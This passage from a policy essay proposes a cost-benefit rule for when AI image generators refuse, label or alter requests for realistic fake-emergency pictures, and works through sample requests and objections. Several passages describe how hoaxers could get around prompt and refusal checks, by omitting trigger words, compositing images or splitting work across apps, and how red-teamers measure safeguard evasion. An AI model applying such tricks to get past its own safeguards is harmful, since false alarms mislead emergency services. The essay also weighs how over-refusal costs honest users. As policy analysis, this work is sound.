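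A company should borrow the subject-matter test from hoax laws but apply it to more subjects. Legislators have reason to keep their lists of subjects short, since a conviction can mean prison. A company that is only deciding when to label an image can cover any danger that would make somebody act.

Judging whether harm is foreseeable requires facts from outside the request. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web before it draws, so a model of that kind could check whether a city is hunting a wolf. The American broadcast rule's threshold has to change, because almost no single picture would meet it. A company that makes millions of pictures should use the average harm instead.

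Actual harm comes too late to guide the response to a request, but it tells the company which kinds of request led to trouble.

### A rule for refusing

These tests fit into one comparison. A model should refuse or alter a request when

*p* × *C* × *s* > *V*

Here *p* is the chance that a request of this kind leads to a false alarm, *C* is the harm a false alarm causes, *s* is the share of those alarms that refusing or altering the image would prevent, and *V* is the value honest users would lose as a result, averaged over all such requests. If several responses pass, the best is the one with the largest gap between the two sides.

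No company seems to have published such a rule for emergency pictures. This one is adapted from the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) that a barge owner is careless when the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an accident times the loss. The extra term, *s*, reflects that a hoaxer who is refused can go elsewhere. A company would do the calculation in advance for broad types of request and train its model on the results, so the model would not have to do it for each picture.

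In the earlier illustration of a named bridge in ruins, five of every 1,000 requests come from hoaxers on an ordinary day, and 50 do on the night of an earthquake nearby. If one hoaxer in ten causes a false alarm and each alarm costs $10,000, the expected cost is $5 a request on the ordinary day and $50 after the earthquake. The other figures in the table are also illustrative. The last two columns show what each response gains over making the picture without a label.

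| Response | Alarms prevented (*s*) | Average loss to honest users (*V*) | Gain per request, ordinary day | Gain per request, night of the earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a visible label | 40% | $1 | $1 | $19 |
| Draw an invented bridge instead | 50% | $2 | $0.50 | $23 |
| Refuse | 60% | $10 | −$7 | $20 |

On the ordinary day, refusing does more harm than good, and adding a label or using an invented bridge is barely better than making the picture as asked. On the night of the earthquake, all three are much better than making it as asked, but the differences among them are too small, given the rough inputs, to show which is best.

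Each term has a weakness. To estimate *p*, the company has to know how many requests of each kind it receives and how many lead to trouble. It has the first number, but it learns of trouble only when the police call or a newspaper runs the story, so it will undercount small false alarms. *p* can also change within an hour, for example when a wolf escapes.

*C* is hard to estimate because rare disasters dominate it. With the earlier figures, one death per 1,000 alarms would raise the average by half, and nobody has enough cases to know whether that rate is right. Officials may also exaggerate, as the police in Daejeon probably did.

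The weakest estimate is *s*. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a way to estimate it in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. A developer hires testers to get around its safeguards, measures how much effort they need, and feeds that into a model of how much the AI still helps someone who wants to do harm. This method suits determined attackers, but most known makers of fake emergencies acted on a whim, so the developer would need to know how many people give up after one refusal. It can see in its logs who rephrases a request, but not who opens another app.

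Complaints are a poor measure of *V*, because honest users who are refused mostly leave without complaining. Joanne Jang of OpenAI argues in Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that companies rarely consider what is lost when they don't act. She mentions the phrase "invisible graveyards," although she finds it too morbid for the ideas and jokes that never happen because a company feared the worst case. The price people would pay for a picture is also a poor measure, since a volunteer fire brigade may need it badly and have no budget.

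### Eight requests

The rule gives fairly clear answers for some requests and only a leaning for others.

| Request | What matters most | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A film still of an invented city in flames | No crew could go there | Make it, with hidden marks only |
| Smoke added to a photograph of a local school, for a fire drill | A hoaxer would want the same picture, but a drill works with a label | Make it with a visible label |
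| A famous castle in ruins, for a lesson | Few people would act on it, and a class doesn't need it unlabeled | Make it with a visible label |
| A named bridge in ruins, on the night of an earthquake nearby | A hoax is unusually likely to work | Change the place |
| A crocodile added to the user's own photograph of a reservoir | Most people are joking, but the place is real | Make it with a visible label |
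| A news page's photograph of a real crash | Honest publishers can use a drawing | Change the style |
| A stranger on the couch, to frighten a husband | The user wants him to believe it | Refuse |
| A phone screenshot of a real city's disaster alert | Many people could act on it at once | Refuse |

The first request would be different with a real city. If a studio needs a clean frame of Los Angeles burning, a label would ruin the image and an invented city would be wrong for the story. The AI company could give the studio unlabeled images under an agreement that makes the studio responsible for how they are used, and keep a log. China's labeling rules already allow something similar. This seems reasonable on an ordinary day, but during an actual fire in Los Angeles, the studio can probably wait a week for the images.

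Changing the place works badly if the user has uploaded a photograph of the bridge, because the edited image would still show the real bridge. The model could still offer a drawing of the damage, but on the night of an earthquake it should refuse to make a realistic version. This would hinder an engineer with an urgent reason for the image, though it is hard to think of many reasons an engineer would need an invented photograph of that damage before morning.

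The label on the crocodile image should state what changed, such as "crocodile added with AI." A joke among colleagues would mostly still work with that label. If a real crocodile were loose and rangers were looking for it, the expected harm would be much greater, and the model should offer a cartoon instead. The same applies to the wolf in Daejeon, where a drawing would have satisfied people who wanted a birthday card.

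The crash picture does harm even though it sends nobody to the wrong place, since the emergency services already know about the crash. Summers's *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images* describes a Facebook page, run from Sri Lanka and posing as an Australian news site, that used AI pictures to illustrate real events in October 2026, including a car that hit a crowd of rugby league fans in Newcastle and an army rollover that killed a soldier. After a woman allegedly stabbed a man in the hand in Sydney, the page showed a man being loaded into an ambulance outside a cinema that looked nothing like the real one. Google's detector found Google's watermark in several of the pictures. In August 2026, Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* reported on AI portraits presented as two officers who had just died on a road in northern England.

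Relatives may see such pictures before they know what happened, and witnesses may later remember the fake as what they saw. These harms are hard to measure, but the rule works without a precise figure because *V* is so small. A responsible newspaper doesn't need an invented photograph of a real crash, since it can use a map or a drawing.

The picture of the stranger on the couch is a close call. Most such pranks end in laughter or an argument, and few bring the police. But the user has said the victim should believe there is an intruder in the house, and that belief makes people call the police. A label would spoil the prank anyway, so refusing takes away only a little more than labeling would. Most users will just ask for a man on the couch and give no reason. For those requests, the model should make the picture with a label, which still suits someone joking about an uninvited houseguest.

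A fake alert that names a real city is the visual equivalent of a false emergency tone. A designer working on a warning app can use an invented city and the word "SAMPLE," so a model can refuse to include a real city's name with almost no harm to honest users.

### Is this censorship in advance?

William Blackstone thought freedom of the press meant "laying no previous restraints upon publications," though anything criminal could be punished afterwards. American courts still treat a government order forbidding publication as the most suspect kind of restriction. Part of the reason also applies to a model's refusal, which comes before anyone knows what the user would have done and gives the user no hearing.

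Unlike a government ban, a company's refusal leaves the user other ways to say the same thing. But if the few biggest companies adopt the same rule, people who can't draw or run their own model would have few alternatives. This is a good reason to prefer labels and alterations to refusals. The model should also tell users what it changed, because a teacher who asks for one bridge and unknowingly gets another could mislead a class. A secret alteration may therefore be worse than a refusal.

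The rule's most serious danger is that it would suppress true information. Someone with a dark photograph of a flooded street might ask a model to brighten it so that rescuers can see the people on the roof. If the model refused to edit any image resembling an emergency, people could die. The rule should therefore apply only to requests that change what the picture shows happening. Hoaxers may try to use this exception to improve a fake, but the model could check an upload for its own company's watermark before sharpening it.

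### Won't hoaxers just use something else?

Some people who are refused a fake emergency image will carry out their hoax another way, and they may not need a picture. Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reports that swatters now use synthetic voices and sound effects to make very believable emergency calls. People with no interest in computing can also use open models. NDPC's *EMRTC Uses AI to Enhance Training Materials* (2025) describes instructors of first responders in New Mexico who use one to make pictures of suspects, crime scenes and bomb parts for their courses.

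Narayanan and Kapoor would measure a model's danger by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do. The rule accounts for marginal risk through *s*. For a swatter with a synthetic voice, *s* is close to zero, and refusing pictures will not stop him. For a landscaper who has Gemini on his phone and wants to play a joke, it is probably high. If good open models become as easy to use as ChatGPT, *s* will fall for everyone, and the rule will then favor making more pictures and relying on marks and control rooms.

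### Won't hoaxers learn what triggers a refusal?

Hoaxers can easily leave words such as "prank" out of a request, but to make a fake that works, they need some of the other details that trigger a refusal. The wolf picture would have been of little use to a hoaxer without a junction that people in Daejeon could recognize.

A hoaxer could still ask for a wolf on a plain background and paste it into a street photograph himself. That takes some skill, and doing it badly leaves traces, so it would restore a little of the difficulty that protected people before image generators. He could also split the work between two apps, and neither company would notice.

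Checks on the finished image are harder to evade than checks on the prompt. In OpenAI's test of the ordinary mode, software that examined the images caught 87.3% of the bad ones, software that read the prompts caught 77.2%, and the two together caught 96.1%. Image checks probably work less well on fake emergencies, because software can recognize pornography from the image alone, but a realistic picture of a wolf doesn't show whether a city is hunting one.

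Keeping the refusal triggers secret would slow hoaxers down, but honest users would not know why a request failed or how to change it. Publishing the general rule and keeping the exact thresholds private seems a fair compromise.

### Honest users bear the cost

This objection is correct, and the rule only limits the problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* explains that critics of safeguards built into models worry about their effects on scientific practice and useful applications, and it finds many of these criticisms compelling.

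Companies could give unlabeled pictures to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. That would suit a film studio, but a village fire brigade or a student filmmaker may not have the paperwork or patience to apply. Labeling requires no application, so companies should usually label realistic pictures of real places and offer verification to people whose work a label would spoil.

A company can also test whether its image generator refuses too much. It could regularly submit requests like those in the Bavarian guidance, count the refusals, and publish the number beside its figures for harmful pictures. Fire instructors could then see which generators would add smoke to a picture of their school before planning a drill that relies on one.
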